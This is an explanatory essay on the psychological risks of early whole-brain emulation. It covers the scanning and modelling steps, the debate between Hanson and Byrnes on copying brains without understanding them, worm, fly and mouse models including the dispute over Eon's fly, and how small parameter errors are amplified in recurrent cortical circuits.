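# Psychological risks of early whole-brain emulation

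## What is an early brain emulation, and what could go wrong with its mind?

Whole-brain emulation, better known as mind uploading, would copy a particular brain into software that thinks and behaves as the original did. Nobody has done it for a human or any other mammal. Neuroscientists have complete connectomes, which are maps of neurons and their connections, for a one-millimetre worm and the fruit fly. Mapping the fly took hundreds of scientists six years, and the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* estimates another 10 to 15 years for the mouse.

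Much of the discussion goes back to Sandberg and Bostrom's technical report *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), which reserves the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces the causes of a brain's behaviour and not only the behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a diary. A language model trained on someone's diary will pick up the writer's style and opinions. If a friend asks it about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it was gone.

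Emulations therefore raise a mental health concern that imitations do not. Brains malfunction because of faults in their parts, and the diary model has none of those parts. An emulation should have all the parts that matter. But an early emulation would be one of the first of a human or other mammal, and its builders would not yet be sure which parts those are.

### One brain, four steps

Take a retired music teacher who has agreed to let a laboratory copy her brain after her death.

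The laboratory first preserves the brain's structure with chemicals, then cuts the brain into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and images each one with an electron microscope. Participants in the Oxford workshop thought the scan would need a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. The process destroys the tissue, so nobody can rescan it for details the microscope missed. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that electron microscopy shows where neurons connect but reveals little about which transmitter a synapse uses, which receptors receive it, or which ion channels are in a cell's membrane. Those details determine how strongly a synapse acts and how readily a neuron fires.

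Next the laboratory turns the images into a model. Software corrects distortions, fills in lost data, traces every cell from section to section, finds the synapses and sorts the cells into types. Human proofreaders fix the tracing errors. The laboratory must then give each component numbers that describe how it behaves, which is harder. Recordings from the living brain would help a great deal, but Zanichelli and colleagues describe datasets that combine structure and activity from the same individual as exceptionally rare, and nobody has a method for recording every neuron in a human head. Many of the numbers in the teacher's model would therefore presumably be estimates, based on how cells that look like hers usually behave.

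Running the model means repeatedly applying rules that determine what each neuron does next, given the input it has just received. The simplest rules add up a neuron's inputs and make it fire when the total passes a threshold. More elaborate ones track the currents through its ion channels. Some models keep the strength of each synapse fixed, while others include plasticity, the lasting change in neurons and connections that underlies learning and memory. Sandberg and Bostrom use round figures of 10^11 neurons and 10^15 connections. No line of the program would represent the teacher's patience with beginners, so the patience, if it appears at all, would have to emerge from the rules, neurons and connections.

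Last, the emulation needs a body and an environment. A body simulator converts its motor signals into movement and sends back sensation, along with some of the chemicals, such as hormones and nutrients, that a brain normally gets from the blood. An environment simulator supplies the surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an "adequate" environment, which gives the emulation enough input for researchers to evaluate it, from a "convincing" one that it could hardly tell from reality. They thought in 2008 that game engines already came close to adequate. They say a convincing environment might be necessary only where the emulation's long-term mental well-being is at stake, as it plainly is for the teacher. They also point out that the spinal cord itself learns. If the laboratory scanned only her brain and attached a generic cord, she might spend months of subjective time essentially paralysed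 while the two adapted to each other.

### How much detail, and how much success

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail at which a brain could be emulated, from large functional modules at level 1 down to quantum interactions at level 11. The middle levels matter most. A level 4 model is a network of firing neurons whose synapses change state. Level 5 adds the ion channels, the voltages and the state of the cell's chemical modulation, and level 6 adds the concentrations of transmitters and of the products of metabolism. In an informal poll at the workshop, participants tended to favour levels 4 to 6 as the detail required. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought that the first emulations might need parts from levels 8 or 9, which track the state and position of protein complexes.

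The show of hands could not settle which biological details a faithful emulation needs, and seventeen years later Zanichelli and colleagues still call this a central, unresolved question. By the 2008 estimates, emulating a human brain in real time takes 10^18 operations per second at level 4 and 10^25 at level 6, ten million times as many. A team short of computing power would therefore have a strong reason to stop at level 4. That level leaves out the action of neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that change how whole populations of neurons respond. Sandberg and Bostrom think modelling them is probably crucial because they affect mood, learning and perception.

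All this rests on Sandberg and Bostrom's explicit premise that to emulate a brain, "we do not need to understand the whole system", only to have a complete database of its parts and the rules by which they change. They later grant that emulation "cannot be achieved without some functional understanding", if only to know which data to collect and how to test the result. Whether copying on those terms can work is a separate question. But if researchers don't know why a given patch of the teacher's cortex is organised as it is, they can't tell by inspecting the finished model whether it will produce a sound mind, so they have to switch it on and watch.

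What would they watch for? The roadmap grades success as follows.

| Level | What Sandberg and Bostrom require |
|---|---|
| 1a, 1b | A list of the brain's parts; a complete scan |
| 2 | A database that matches the scan to the parts |
| 3 | Basic brain activity typical of the species, such as sleep or waking states |
| 4 | The full range of the species' behaviour and capacity to learn |
| 5 | Activity closer to the original's than to any other brain's, with most memories and skills intact |
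| 6a | Acceptance in a social role, such as a job |
| 6b | Conscious experience of the same kind as the original's |
| 6c | Survival of the original person |

A copy can meet one of these levels and fail the next. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes a modest example, a fruit fly model that Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, made public in March 2026. The model runs 139,255 neurons and roughly fifty million synapses inside a simulated body. The simulated fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae, but it cannot form a memory because the model has no rules for plasticity. It is therefore partway to level 3 and clearly short of level 4.

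With a person the gaps are wider, and the criteria are less help because none of the nine mentions mental health. Someone in the middle of a psychotic episode still has sleeping and waking states, so an emulation could reach level 3 and be deeply disturbed. Level 5, which sounds much more demanding, depends partly on whether the emulation resembles the original person more than it resembles anyone else. A copy of the teacher that had her memories and her touch at the keyboard would still pass that comparison if it also had a new and unshakeable terror of the laboratory staff. It might even hold down a job, as many people with serious mental illness do.

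### What counts as going wrong

Psychological malfunction in an emulation is a lasting disturbance of thought, perception, mood, memory or motivation that the original person did not have. The teacher's new terror is an example. An hour of confusion after start-up is not malfunction if it passes. A depressed copy of a depressed man is not malfunctioning either, however bad the depression may be for him, because the copying has succeeded.

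An emulation could also have incompatible mental states, a phrase with two meanings. It can refer to states that conflict within one mind. For example, an emulation might feel starving and uncomfortably full at the same moment because two parts of its body model were sending contradictory signals. It can also refer to states that a human mind could not hold or share. Suppose an engineer fed network traffic straight into the teacher's sensory cortex, and in time she came to feel congestion the way other people feel an itch. She might not mind the feeling, but no human would ever have had it, and she could not explain it to one.

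An outside observer could in principle establish that an emulation's behaviour was disturbed, whether or not the emulation had experiences. An emulation could suffer only if it had experiences, and philosophers dispute whether it would.

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, argues that a good enough emulation would be conscious. He imagines replacing the neurons of a living brain one at a time with computational parts that do exactly the same job, so that behaviour never changes. Consciousness must then vanish suddenly, fade gradually, or stay. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single tiny component would have ended a full inner life, which he finds extremely unlikely. He also rejects gradual fading, because it would produce people who had lost most of their experience and sincerely noticed nothing. He concludes that consciousness would stay, and therefore that it depends on how a system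 is organised, not on what it is made of. The argument is good, but it concerns perfect replacements. An early emulation is by definition a copy whose accuracy nobody can confirm, and the argument does not settle how much of the organisation can be missing before the experience changes or stops.

On the other side, Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, doubts that a wiring diagram would be enough. He accepts that a belief may be just a state with a certain role in perception, inference and action. He finds the same claim much less plausible for motivation or for the experience of seeing green, and he thinks the answer depends on which theory of consciousness is true. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, takes up one possibility Mandelbaum raises, that consciousness arises from the exchange of information between electrical and chemical forms in real neural tissue. If so,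 a copy made at the level of whole neurons would have no experience. Mandelbaum's doubt about motivation also implies, though he does not put it this way, that a copy might keep the teacher's beliefs but lose her drives, which would be a malfunction even if the copy felt nothing.

Any claim that an emulation would suffer therefore assumes that a running copy can have experiences, while claims about disturbed behaviour do not require that assumption.

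### Who raised the worry

The earliest direct statement of the risk to an emulation's mind seems to be one sentence in *If Uploads Come First*, by the economist Hanson (1994). He wrote that an upload without any connection to the world would probably go crazy or attempt suicide. He expected the same of most "proto-uploads", models that are not quite good enough and fail on important details such as the hormonal regulation of emotions. The roboticist Moravec (1992) had already argued in *Pigs in Cyberspace* that a human mind inside a machine would need a simulated body to stay sane, but he was writing about living conditions, not faulty copies.

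Others have since raised the same point, usually in passing. In *Under What Conditions Would You Upload* (2016), a blog post about his own short story, the philosopher Schwitzgebel remarked that the first uploaded people "might be seriously psychologically impaired" even if they were conscious. Sandberg, whose *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) Chomanski credits with pioneering ethical reflection on emulation, warns in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that flawed early scans could lead to "brain-damaged emulations we have a duty to take care of".

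Little has been written about how an emulation's mind could go wrong. Hanson and Schwitzgebel give the problem about a sentence each, and neither works out how a particular error would lead to a particular symptom. Technical writers mostly don't discuss it. The 2007 workshop deliberately avoided ethics and personal identity, and Zanichelli and colleagues exclude ethics, consciousness and the preservation of personality from their survey. They also estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, which may be enough to explain why the literature is so small. Anyone who wants to know how an emulation might break down has to reason from neuroscience, medicine and the few animal models that exist, and applying these to a human emulation always requires inference.

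### Three sources of trouble

Hanson's sentence runs together two things that are worth separating, and elsewhere in the same article there is a third.

Errors in the copy are the most obvious source of psychological problems. The scan may miss a receptor, the software may misjudge a synapse's strength, or the model may be too coarse to include something the mind depended on. Hanson's missing hormones are an example. These problems would be present from the moment the emulation started, and kind treatment or pleasant surroundings would not remove their cause.

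Unsuitable living conditions could harm even a flawless copy, as they would have harmed the original. Moravec says that people in sensory deprivation tanks begin to hallucinate after about twelve hours. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a 1966 experiment in which sensory or motor deprivation appeared to cause intellectual and perceptual deficits within a few days. Mandelbaum considers supplying a body and some objects to interact with a small obstacle at most, compared with copying a brain. But a body that is good enough for thinking may not be good enough to live in for years.

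Later change is anything that happens to a mind after a good copy has started well in decent surroundings. Some of it might come with age. Hanson speculates that uploads could go crazy "in some now unknown way" after a few hundred or a few thousand years of subjective experience, which is longer than any human brain has lasted. Other people could also cause it. Chomanski quotes Sandberg as saying that an emulation's mental states "can be erased or changed by anybody with access to the system".

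The three can contribute to one another. If a copying error frightens the teacher's emulation, a well-meaning technician might turn down the activity of whatever region seems responsible. This may stop the fear, but the technician would also have begun to edit a mind that nobody there understands.

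## Can a brain be copied without understanding how it works?

Sandberg and Bostrom's premise is that a complete list of parts can take the place of understanding. Hanson defends a version of it in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a future economy of emulations. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, quotes Hanson's argument at length and then argues against it in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023). Byrnes spends much of his time on reverse-engineering, which means working out what each part of the brain does and why.

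If Hanson is right, the laboratory can make a healthy copy of the music teacher while knowing very little about how her brain works, but if Byrnes is right, it will leave things out of the copy without noticing, and her sanity may depend on some of them.

### Hanson's argument from signals

A brain takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals out, and Hanson thinks evolution shaped it to do this robustly and efficiently. A signal processor isn't robust if every stray chemical change disturbs its signals. He therefore expects the physical variables that carry signals to be largely isolated from the far more numerous variables that don't, so that changes elsewhere in the brain rarely affect the parts that encode mental states.

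He cites artificial ears and eyes as evidence, which work because engineers could reproduce the signals without rebuilding the organ. He adds that most brain signals seem to be spikes, brief electrical pulses that are easy to distinguish from a cell's other activity.

Brain cells are small and have limited complexity, so Hanson thinks that within a thousand years at most, scientists will know in detail how cells encode, transform and transmit signals, and will be able to read a cell's state from a good scan. Engineers can emulate any signal processing they understand. Since a brain's signal processing is the sum of its cells' signal processing, emulating every cell emulates the whole brain, though it takes proportionally more resources.

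Copying a brain this way doesn't require knowing why the teacher's auditory cortex is arranged as it is. It does require a great deal of knowledge about cells, and Hanson allows up to a millennium to get it. The first emulations may well come before that work is finished, so even if the argument is sound, it is a reason to expect good copies eventually and gives little indication of how good the early ones will be.

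The case for copying a brain without understanding it depends mostly on the claim that signals deep inside the brain are isolated from the chemistry around them. Cochlear implants support this claim less than they seem to. An implant sends a crude signal to a living brain, which then spends months learning to use it. This is good evidence that a healthy brain can cope with poor input, but much weaker evidence that its internal signals are isolated.

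### Four things a parts list could miss

Byrnes agrees with Hanson that the work should begin with a human connectome. On the route Byrnes prefers, researchers then work out how the brain functions, discover that the scan missed something essential, and go back to measure it. Because the teacher's brain is gone, a later team could at best replace the missing measurements with data from other people.

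He doesn't think anyone can build an emulation that nobody understands and that breaks whenever anyone alters it. He says he would like to be wrong, because such an emulation would be harder to misuse than one with readable code. He gives eight reasons for his doubt, four of which bear most closely on an emulation's mind.

During breastfeeding, oxytocin neurons in the mother's hypothalamus fire together in a burst every few minutes, and each burst sends a pulse of the hormone into the blood that makes the milk flow. Physiologists did not know how the cells kept time with one another. Neither synapses nor electrical junctions linked them, so even a perfect wiring diagram would have shown no connection. In Gareth Leng's 2008 computer model, the cells coordinate by releasing oxytocin and other chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals, and these chemicals spread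 through the surrounding tissue. That explanation took about twenty years to build.

Byrnes argues that a modeller who knows these cells pulse during suckling can simply write the pulses into the program, while deriving them from the properties of individual cells takes decades of research, even with the advantages Leng's group had. Its neurons were unusually accessible, and it had a known result to aim for.

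An animal that eats something new and feels sick a few hours later will avoid that food afterwards. If the sickness comes within minutes, or only after several days, no aversion forms. Byrnes cites a 2015 study by Adaikkan and Rosenblum, who found that a new taste sets off two molecular processes in the insular cortex after 15 to 30 minutes. One subsides after three hours and the other after eight, and the nausea presumably acts on whichever processes are still active. A laboratory that tested such neurons for a few seconds at a time would see the same cell respond differently to the same input for no visible reason.

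Byrnes admits that few people would mind if the teacher's emulation had no taste aversions. He suspects that similar slow traces make it easier to recall an idea used three hours ago than one last used yesterday, and losing that advantage would matter much more. But he only vaguely remembers a paper on the subject and couldn't find it, so the extension to ordinary thinking is a guess.

Byrnes's example of the cell nucleus is more contentious. Most neuroscientists think that learning mainly changes synapses. A minority, among them David Glanzman and Randy Gallistel, argue that neurons also store information in the nucleus, for instance by changing which genes are active. An electron microscope would not record such changes. Byrnes thinks the minority go much too far, but he includes the example because a process can play a small part in human learning and still be too important to leave out.

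Ionotropic receptors let ions flow into a neuron immediately, which is easy to model. Metabotropic receptors set off a chain of chemical reactions inside the cell that can have almost any effect, such as changing the rule for how its synapses learn, altering gene activity, or raising or lowering the amount of a signalling chemical. These effects can last for almost any length of time. To model them accurately from the bottom up, researchers would have to trace the reactions by experiment in every kind of neuron that has metabotropic receptors.

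Byrnes says he isn't an expert on this, but figures from Zanichelli and colleagues suggest how big the job is. In the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, researchers have matched 461 pairs of receptors and neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that neurons use as signals. Some peptides act on several receptors, and some receptors respond to several peptides. Studies of the mouse brain have found between 500 and 850 peptides, about half of them classical neuropeptides.

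### How would anyone know the list was complete?

Hanson could reply that all four examples are facts about cells, and that scientists discovered them and can add them to the list. But Byrnes's main objection is that a modeller who doesn't know what a part is for can't tell which omissions matter.

Suppose the teacher's emulation runs but cannot keep a regular pattern of sleep. An engineer who understands the body clock might suspect the astrocytes, support cells in the hypothalamus whose daily cycles of gene activity influence the clock (another of Byrnes's eight examples). Without that knowledge, the engineer could suspect almost anything the model leaves out. Until a simulation reproduces the brain's behaviour, Byrnes writes, "you just have a bad model and no clue how to fix it". Even if the behaviour matched, nobody could say whether it matched closely enough for that part of the brain.

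The researchers at least knew what they were trying to reproduce with milk release. A person's mood is a much vaguer target, and the teacher is no longer there for comparison.

I find one of Byrnes's supporting arguments weaker.

He argues that reverse-engineering the brain may take no more work than cataloguing its parts, because only about 20,000 protein-coding genes specify the whole body, including the brain, which limits the brain to perhaps a few thousand functional components. But the same genes also build the unusual receptors and synapses. If they limit the number of functions, they should also limit the variety of parts, at least loosely, and Hanson's argument depends on the catalogue of parts being finite.

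### Chemistry outside the wiring diagram

Mandelbaum's *Everything and More* bases a philosophical objection on the same chemistry. He cites the neurobiologists Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder, who report that neuromodulators act on every neuron and synapse in the worm's connectome. A modulator can switch a whole circuit on or off, or make a steadily firing neuron fire in bursts. Mandelbaum finds it implausible that chemistry could change the basic function of every neuron without affecting the mind.

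Mandelbaum's best evidence that psychology depends on more than wiring comes from drugs. He quotes two supporters of connectomics, Morgan and Lichtman, who accept that drugs can quickly bring on sleep, tranquillity or hallucinations, probably without changing the connectome. If a drug can make a healthy person hallucinate while the wiring stays the same, a copy with perfect wiring and the wrong chemistry might hallucinate too, though Mandelbaum doesn't draw this implication.

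Mandelbaum thinks this leaves supporters of emulation with two options. They can accept that consciousness needs biological tissue, in which case the copy feels nothing. Or they can say that the functions that matter lie below the level of the neuron, a view he calls subneural functionalism. The copy might then have a mind, but its builders would need far more data, and emulation would lose its main attraction, that it seemed easier than understanding the brain. He adds that a copy without motivation would do nothing on its own. On many theories it would not even have beliefs, because a belief is partly defined by how it combines with desires to produce action.

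This is a strong case against copying the wiring alone, but Hanson proposes scans with chemical as well as spatial detail, and Sandberg and Bostrom's levels 5 and 6 include the chemistry of modulation. Subneural functionalism also doesn't have to extend to single molecules, where Mandelbaum says emulation becomes unfeasible. Mandelbaum's objection is strongest against the less detailed level 4 copy.

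Kenneth Miller, a theoretical neuroscientist at Columbia University, raised a more practical doubt in a 2015 essay for The New York Times. He saw no reason in principle why scientists could not someday rebuild a mind from the structure of its brain. But he thought existing methods probably fell far short of preserving the necessary details in a dead brain. The teacher's laboratory has to preserve her brain before its researchers know which details they will need.

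### What the animal models have managed

Several teams have tried to build working models from real nervous systems. The table is based on Zanichelli and colleagues and, for the newest fly model, on Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026).

| Model | Copied from the animal | Fitted or assumed | What it did | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWorm, from 2011 | Wiring | Many ion channels, using data from other species | Basic crawling | Sensory feedback, navigation, learning |
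| BAAIWorm, 2024 | Wiring and cell shapes for 136 neurons | Synapse properties, to match recordings | Zigzag crawling towards a chemical | More than half the neurons; other behaviour |
| Shiu's fly brain, 2024 | Wiring of over 127,400 neurons | Transmitter types; one scaling factor for all synapses | Activity in feeding and grooming circuits | A body, spontaneous activity, learning |
| Eon's fly, 2026 | Fly brain wiring; a scanned fly body | Links between brain and body; control of walking | Walking, turning, grooming, feeding | Most learning, hormones and internal states |
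| Mouse visual cortex, 2020 | Cell types and densities | Connection strengths, to match recordings | Realistic responses to moving patterns | The rest of the brain; behaviour |

The worm ought to be the easy case. Biologists published a map of its wiring in 1986, pieced together from five animals, and now have about ten connectomes from individual worms. Real worms learn to approach smells they associate with food and avoid those they associate with harm, but neither worm model does this. Davy Deng, a doctoral student at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that the failure to emulate the worm shows that a wiring diagram alone doesn't hold enough information to simulate a brain.

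An experiment by Randi and colleagues, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe, supports the same conclusion. The team activated neurons in the worm's head with light, watched which others responded, and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict, because neurons were also communicating through chemicals outside their synapses. This is evidence against any version of Hanson's argument that assumes neurons signal only through spikes and synapses. He could still count these chemicals as signals and ask for a list that includes them.

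The worm may also make the problem look harder than it is. It relies unusually heavily on signalling outside the synapses, and many of its neurons don't fire spikes. Its modellers have lacked basic measurements. The BAAIWorm team could check only five representative neurons against electrical recordings, and estimated the others by grouping neurons with similar functions. So work on the worm hasn't shown that emulation requires reverse-engineering, because nobody has finished the measurements Hanson asks for. Measuring how every neuron in the worm turns input into output, as Haspel and colleagues proposed in 2023, would be a fair test of his argument, but would take thousands of hours of experiments.

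The lobster has a circuit of about thirty neurons that drives the rhythmic movements of its stomach. Byrnes quotes an account of it from the book *The Idea of the Brain*, warning that he hasn't checked it. According to the book, researchers have long known how the neurons are connected, but after decades of recording and computer modelling they still don't fully understand how the circuit produces its few functions. The same neuron can behave quite differently in two animals, and a cell can change its composition over time.

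Hanson's argument only requires that a circuit can be copied, and failing to explain the circuit doesn't rule that out. The variation between animals is a bigger problem for him, because it means that a cell's type may not reveal how that particular cell behaves. Marder's work adds a related problem called parameter degeneracy, in which different settings of neurons and synapses can produce much the same overall activity. A model can therefore match the recordings with the wrong settings, and may then fail in conditions that nobody recorded.

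The fruit fly provides Hanson's best evidence. Philip Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron in their model the same simple firing rule. They took synapse counts from the connectome and used predicted transmitter types to decide which neurons excite and which inhibit. They fitted a single number, the overall strength of a synapse, so that activating the fly's sugar sensors made a feeding neuron fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum. The model had no gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells) and almost no neuromodulation. Even so, 91 per cent of its 164 experimental predictions were correct, and it revealed that a little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding.

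The result is remarkable for such a crude model, and it suggests that wiring carries a lot of information. But the researchers concentrated on feeding and grooming, where earlier experiments had already shown what the circuits do. Ila Fiete, an MIT neuroscientist who thinks consciousness transfer could be possible, told the McGovern Institute that the challenge will be to do the same for a whole brain, where nobody knows exactly what most of the circuits do. Feeding and grooming responses are also fast, whereas Byrnes's examples mostly concern processes that take minutes or hours. Shiu's model leaves out those slower processes, so its success doesn't count against the examples.

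### The fly that Eon said it had uploaded

Eon Systems announced its embodied fly on 8 March 2026, with Shiu's model as the brain. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) credited the fly with "91% behavior accuracy". Shiu's 2024 model, which had no body, got the same score. If the 91% comes from that model, it doesn't measure how well the embodied fly behaves.

Andregg said the result needed only four things: the connections, their weights, a map of which neurons excite or inhibit, and the simple firing rule. Two days later, Eon Systems published a fuller account that describes several more components. The simulated fly follows taste cues to food, stops to clean off virtual dust, and eats. A few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, control this behavior, whereas a real fly has more than a thousand such neurons. In the simulation, two steer and another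 sets forward speed. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turn these commands into leg movements. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron should affect the body. It calls the fly's vision somewhat "decorative" because what the fly sees has little effect on what it does.

Eon Systems acknowledges that hunger, arousal, recent experience and learning change how a real fly responds, and that its model largely lacks them. The company warns against treating the demonstration as proof that structure alone is enough to reproduce everything a fly does.

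Outside critics went further. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes research on brain emulation, objected that the movements were routines built into the body and that the connectome only switched them on. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* recounts that neuroscientists asked whether the model's neural activity included the bump that tracks a real fly's heading. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Kenneth Hayworth, an Eon adviser and president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, said he had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Hanson, another of Eon's advisers, reposted the comment.

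The most telling criticism was an experiment by Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington, which used deep reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to connect a model of the worm's nervous system to a simulated fly body. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that the combination walked like a fly. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus told the magazine that any random network might walk if connected to the body this way, and that Eon had not published enough for anyone to tell whether its model was better than that. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, accepted that the model was not "a full blown copy of a fly".

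The comparison isn't exact. The Transmitter says Eon also used deep reinforcement learning, while Eon describes imitation-trained controllers and links it set by hand. The reviewers of *The digital sphinx*, Brunton's paper, pointed out that her group had not tried a shuffled or random network in place of the worm's. They also noted that worms crawl rhythmically, so the training may have used a real rhythm, and that the method might fail for behaviour such as navigating by sight.

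Brunton's group knew from the start that its model was nonsense. One reviewer asked whether the group could otherwise have found this out by studying the finished model. The question matters more for a human emulation. It is close to Byrnes's objection, and it applies to any team that uses machine learning to fill in what a scan has missed.

### Mice, and other individuals' data

No model yet runs a whole mouse brain from its connectome, so tests in mammals compare neural activity rather than behaviour. The Allen Institute's 2020 model of the mouse visual cortex simulates about 52,000 neurons in detail, surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. Its makers adjusted the connections until the neurons fired at rates similar to those in living mice. Three years later, Rimehaug and colleagues found that the model did not match recordings of how electric current flows through the layers of the cortex.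 They improved the model by changing connection strengths and adding feedback connections, as Zanichelli and colleagues describe.

Both sides could cite this episode as evidence. The model had passed its earlier tests and was still wrong, as Byrnes would expect. But the researchers found and reduced the error by comparing the model with new data, without a complete theory of the visual cortex. They could do so because they had living mice to record from.

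The best mouse dataset so far combines structure and activity from one animal. The MICrONS consortium recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex and then mapped a cubic millimetre of the same tissue, which holds about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The mapped tissue is roughly 0.2 per cent of the brain. For a whole mouse brain, Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate for the Wellcome Trust of $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for human proofreading, though automated tracing has improved since then.

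The teacher's laboratory would have to fill many gaps with data from other people, and animal studies have had mixed results with this approach. Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on recordings from eight mice, and it predicted individual neurons' responses to new films better than networks each trained on a single mouse. But in young zebrafish, training a model on two fish first did not improve its predictions for a third. Zanichelli and colleagues caution against concluding much from that one attempt. Neither model copied the animals' wiring, so these results show only whether activity data from some animals help predict activity in another.

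### What a human emulation would lack

The gaps are much larger for the human brain. The largest piece imaged at the level of synapses is about a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, removed during epilepsy surgery. It is 0.00007 per cent of the brain. Software found about 16,000 cells in it, but the first release included only 104 that human experts had checked, and each check took more than three and a half hours. At current speeds, imaging a whole human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes.

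More microscopes would eventually solve that problem, but they would not record the brain at work. During surgery, a single probe can record up to about 100 human neurons at once, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be possible, for both physical and ethical reasons. Builders of a human emulation would therefore have to infer how each cell behaves from its structure and chemistry, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

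Researchers also lack data on much of the brain's chemistry. They can track only a handful of neuromodulators and neuropeptides in living mice, out of the hundreds of signalling molecules in the brain, and most models leave neuromodulation out. Even some simple facts are uncertain, such as how many synapses a neuron has in different areas of the human brain, or what share of its connections are local.

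Computing power is less of an obstacle than it was. Lu and colleagues have simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain contains, at 65 to 119 times slower than real time. They estimated the connections from brain scans that cannot show single neurons, so the model has hardly any of a particular person's wiring, even though they adjusted it to match scans of a person's brain activity.

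Zanichelli and colleagues propose starting with small animals. Researchers would collect data on the wiring, chemistry and activity of the same worm, fish or fly, and test which details a faithful model must include. They would then use the results to infer function from structure in mammals. Some of the data are already arriving. A fly map published in Nature in June 2026 traces how the nervous system interacts with the rest of the body, which earlier maps left out, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*.

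This plan partly answers Byrnes. A modeller can learn whether a feature matters, without knowing what it is for, by removing it from a simulated fly and seeing whether the behaviour changes. But the method can only reveal what matters for fly behaviour. A chemical detail that doesn't affect grooming might still help keep a person's mood steady, and a laboratory that had tested its list of parts on flies would have no reason to look for it.

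## How could small errors in the copy turn into a disturbed mind?

Even if a laboratory left no parts out of its model of the music teacher, it would get some of the numbers wrong. The harm depends less on how many errors there are than on whether they cancel one another out.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Suppose a neuron adds up 10,000 equal inputs, and the laboratory misreads each one independently by about 20 per cent, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The error in the total grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, while the total grows with the number itself. The total is therefore off by about 20 per cent divided by 100 (the square root of 10,000), or 0.2 per cent.

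Now suppose the laboratory reads every input 2 per cent too high. The errors don't cancel, so the total is also 2 per cent too high. The total is ten times less accurate than before, even though each reading is ten times more accurate.

Real errors would be partly independent and partly shared, and even a small shared part matters. If each input is misread by about 20 per cent, and just 1 per cent of the variance in those errors comes from a cause common to all the inputs, the total would be off by about 2 per cent. Averaging over more inputs would barely reduce this, because the shared errors don't cancel out.

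Shared errors are easy to make. A laboratory that can't measure a synapse's strength will estimate it from something visible, such as its size, and if the formula overestimates strength, it will do so at every synapse. Shiu's fly model used one number to set the strength of every synapse. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) studied noise in a simulated piece of rat cortex that has a similar shared setting, the concentration of calcium outside the cells. This concentration affects how readily the model's 36 million synapses release transmitter, and changing it can shift the whole circuit from scattered to synchronised firing.

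Filling gaps with averages can also give many cells the same fault. *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems* (Marder, 2023) describes 164 model neurons that all fired one spike and then held a plateau, despite having very different conductances, which measure how easily ions cross the cell membrane. A model neuron built from their average conductances fired three spikes per burst, which none of the 164 did. The teacher's laboratory could repeat a mistake like this in every cell of a given type.

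### Circuits that feed back on themselves

An error of 2 per cent may do little harm where signals only travel forward. But cortical neurons also excite neighbours that excite them in return. In the simplest circuit of this kind, activity settles at

activity = input / (1 − w)

where w is the share of its own activity that the circuit feeds back to itself. If w is 0.95, one unit of input produces another 0.95, which produces 0.95 of that, and so on until the total reaches 20. The table shows what happens if a copy gets w slightly wrong.

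| Error in w | w in the copy | Input multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 2% too low | 0.931 | 14.5 |
| None | 0.95 | 20 |
| 0.2% too high | 0.952 | 21 |
| 2% too high | 0.969 | 32 |
| 5% too high | 0.9975 | 400 |
| Just over 5% too high | 1 or more | No limit: activity runs away |

The independent 20 per cent misreadings, which put the total off by 0.2 per cent, would change this circuit's response by about 4 per cent. The shared 2 per cent error would increase the response by more than half.

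The circuit is an illustration, but recordings suggest that real cortex is similarly sensitive. In *Between Perfectly Critical and Fully Irregular*, Wilting and Priesemann (2019) estimated how many further spikes one extra spike directly triggers, on average, in monkey prefrontal cortex, cat visual cortex and rat hippocampus. The median was 0.98 and the range 0.963 to 0.998. At 0.98, one extra spike leads to about 50 spikes in all. If a copy raised that figure by 2 per cent, to 0.9996, the total would be 2,500, and the activity would take about ten seconds to die away instead of a fifth of a second.

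The recordings indicate that cortex works in the range where amplification is steep, but they don't show that an emulation must be accurate to within 2 per cent. The value of 0.98 depends on the four-millisecond time step that Wilting and Priesemann chose, and a 2 per cent error in that value isn't the same as a 2 per cent error in every synapse. Their model also assumes that each spike has the same average effect however busy the network is, whereas real neurons have a maximum firing rate.

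### How living neurons correct themselves

Living brains face the same problem. A neuron can last for decades, but it replaces the proteins that control its firing within hours, days or weeks, and the replacements never match exactly. It keeps working because it adjusts itself to keep its activity within a working range, which is called homeostatic regulation.

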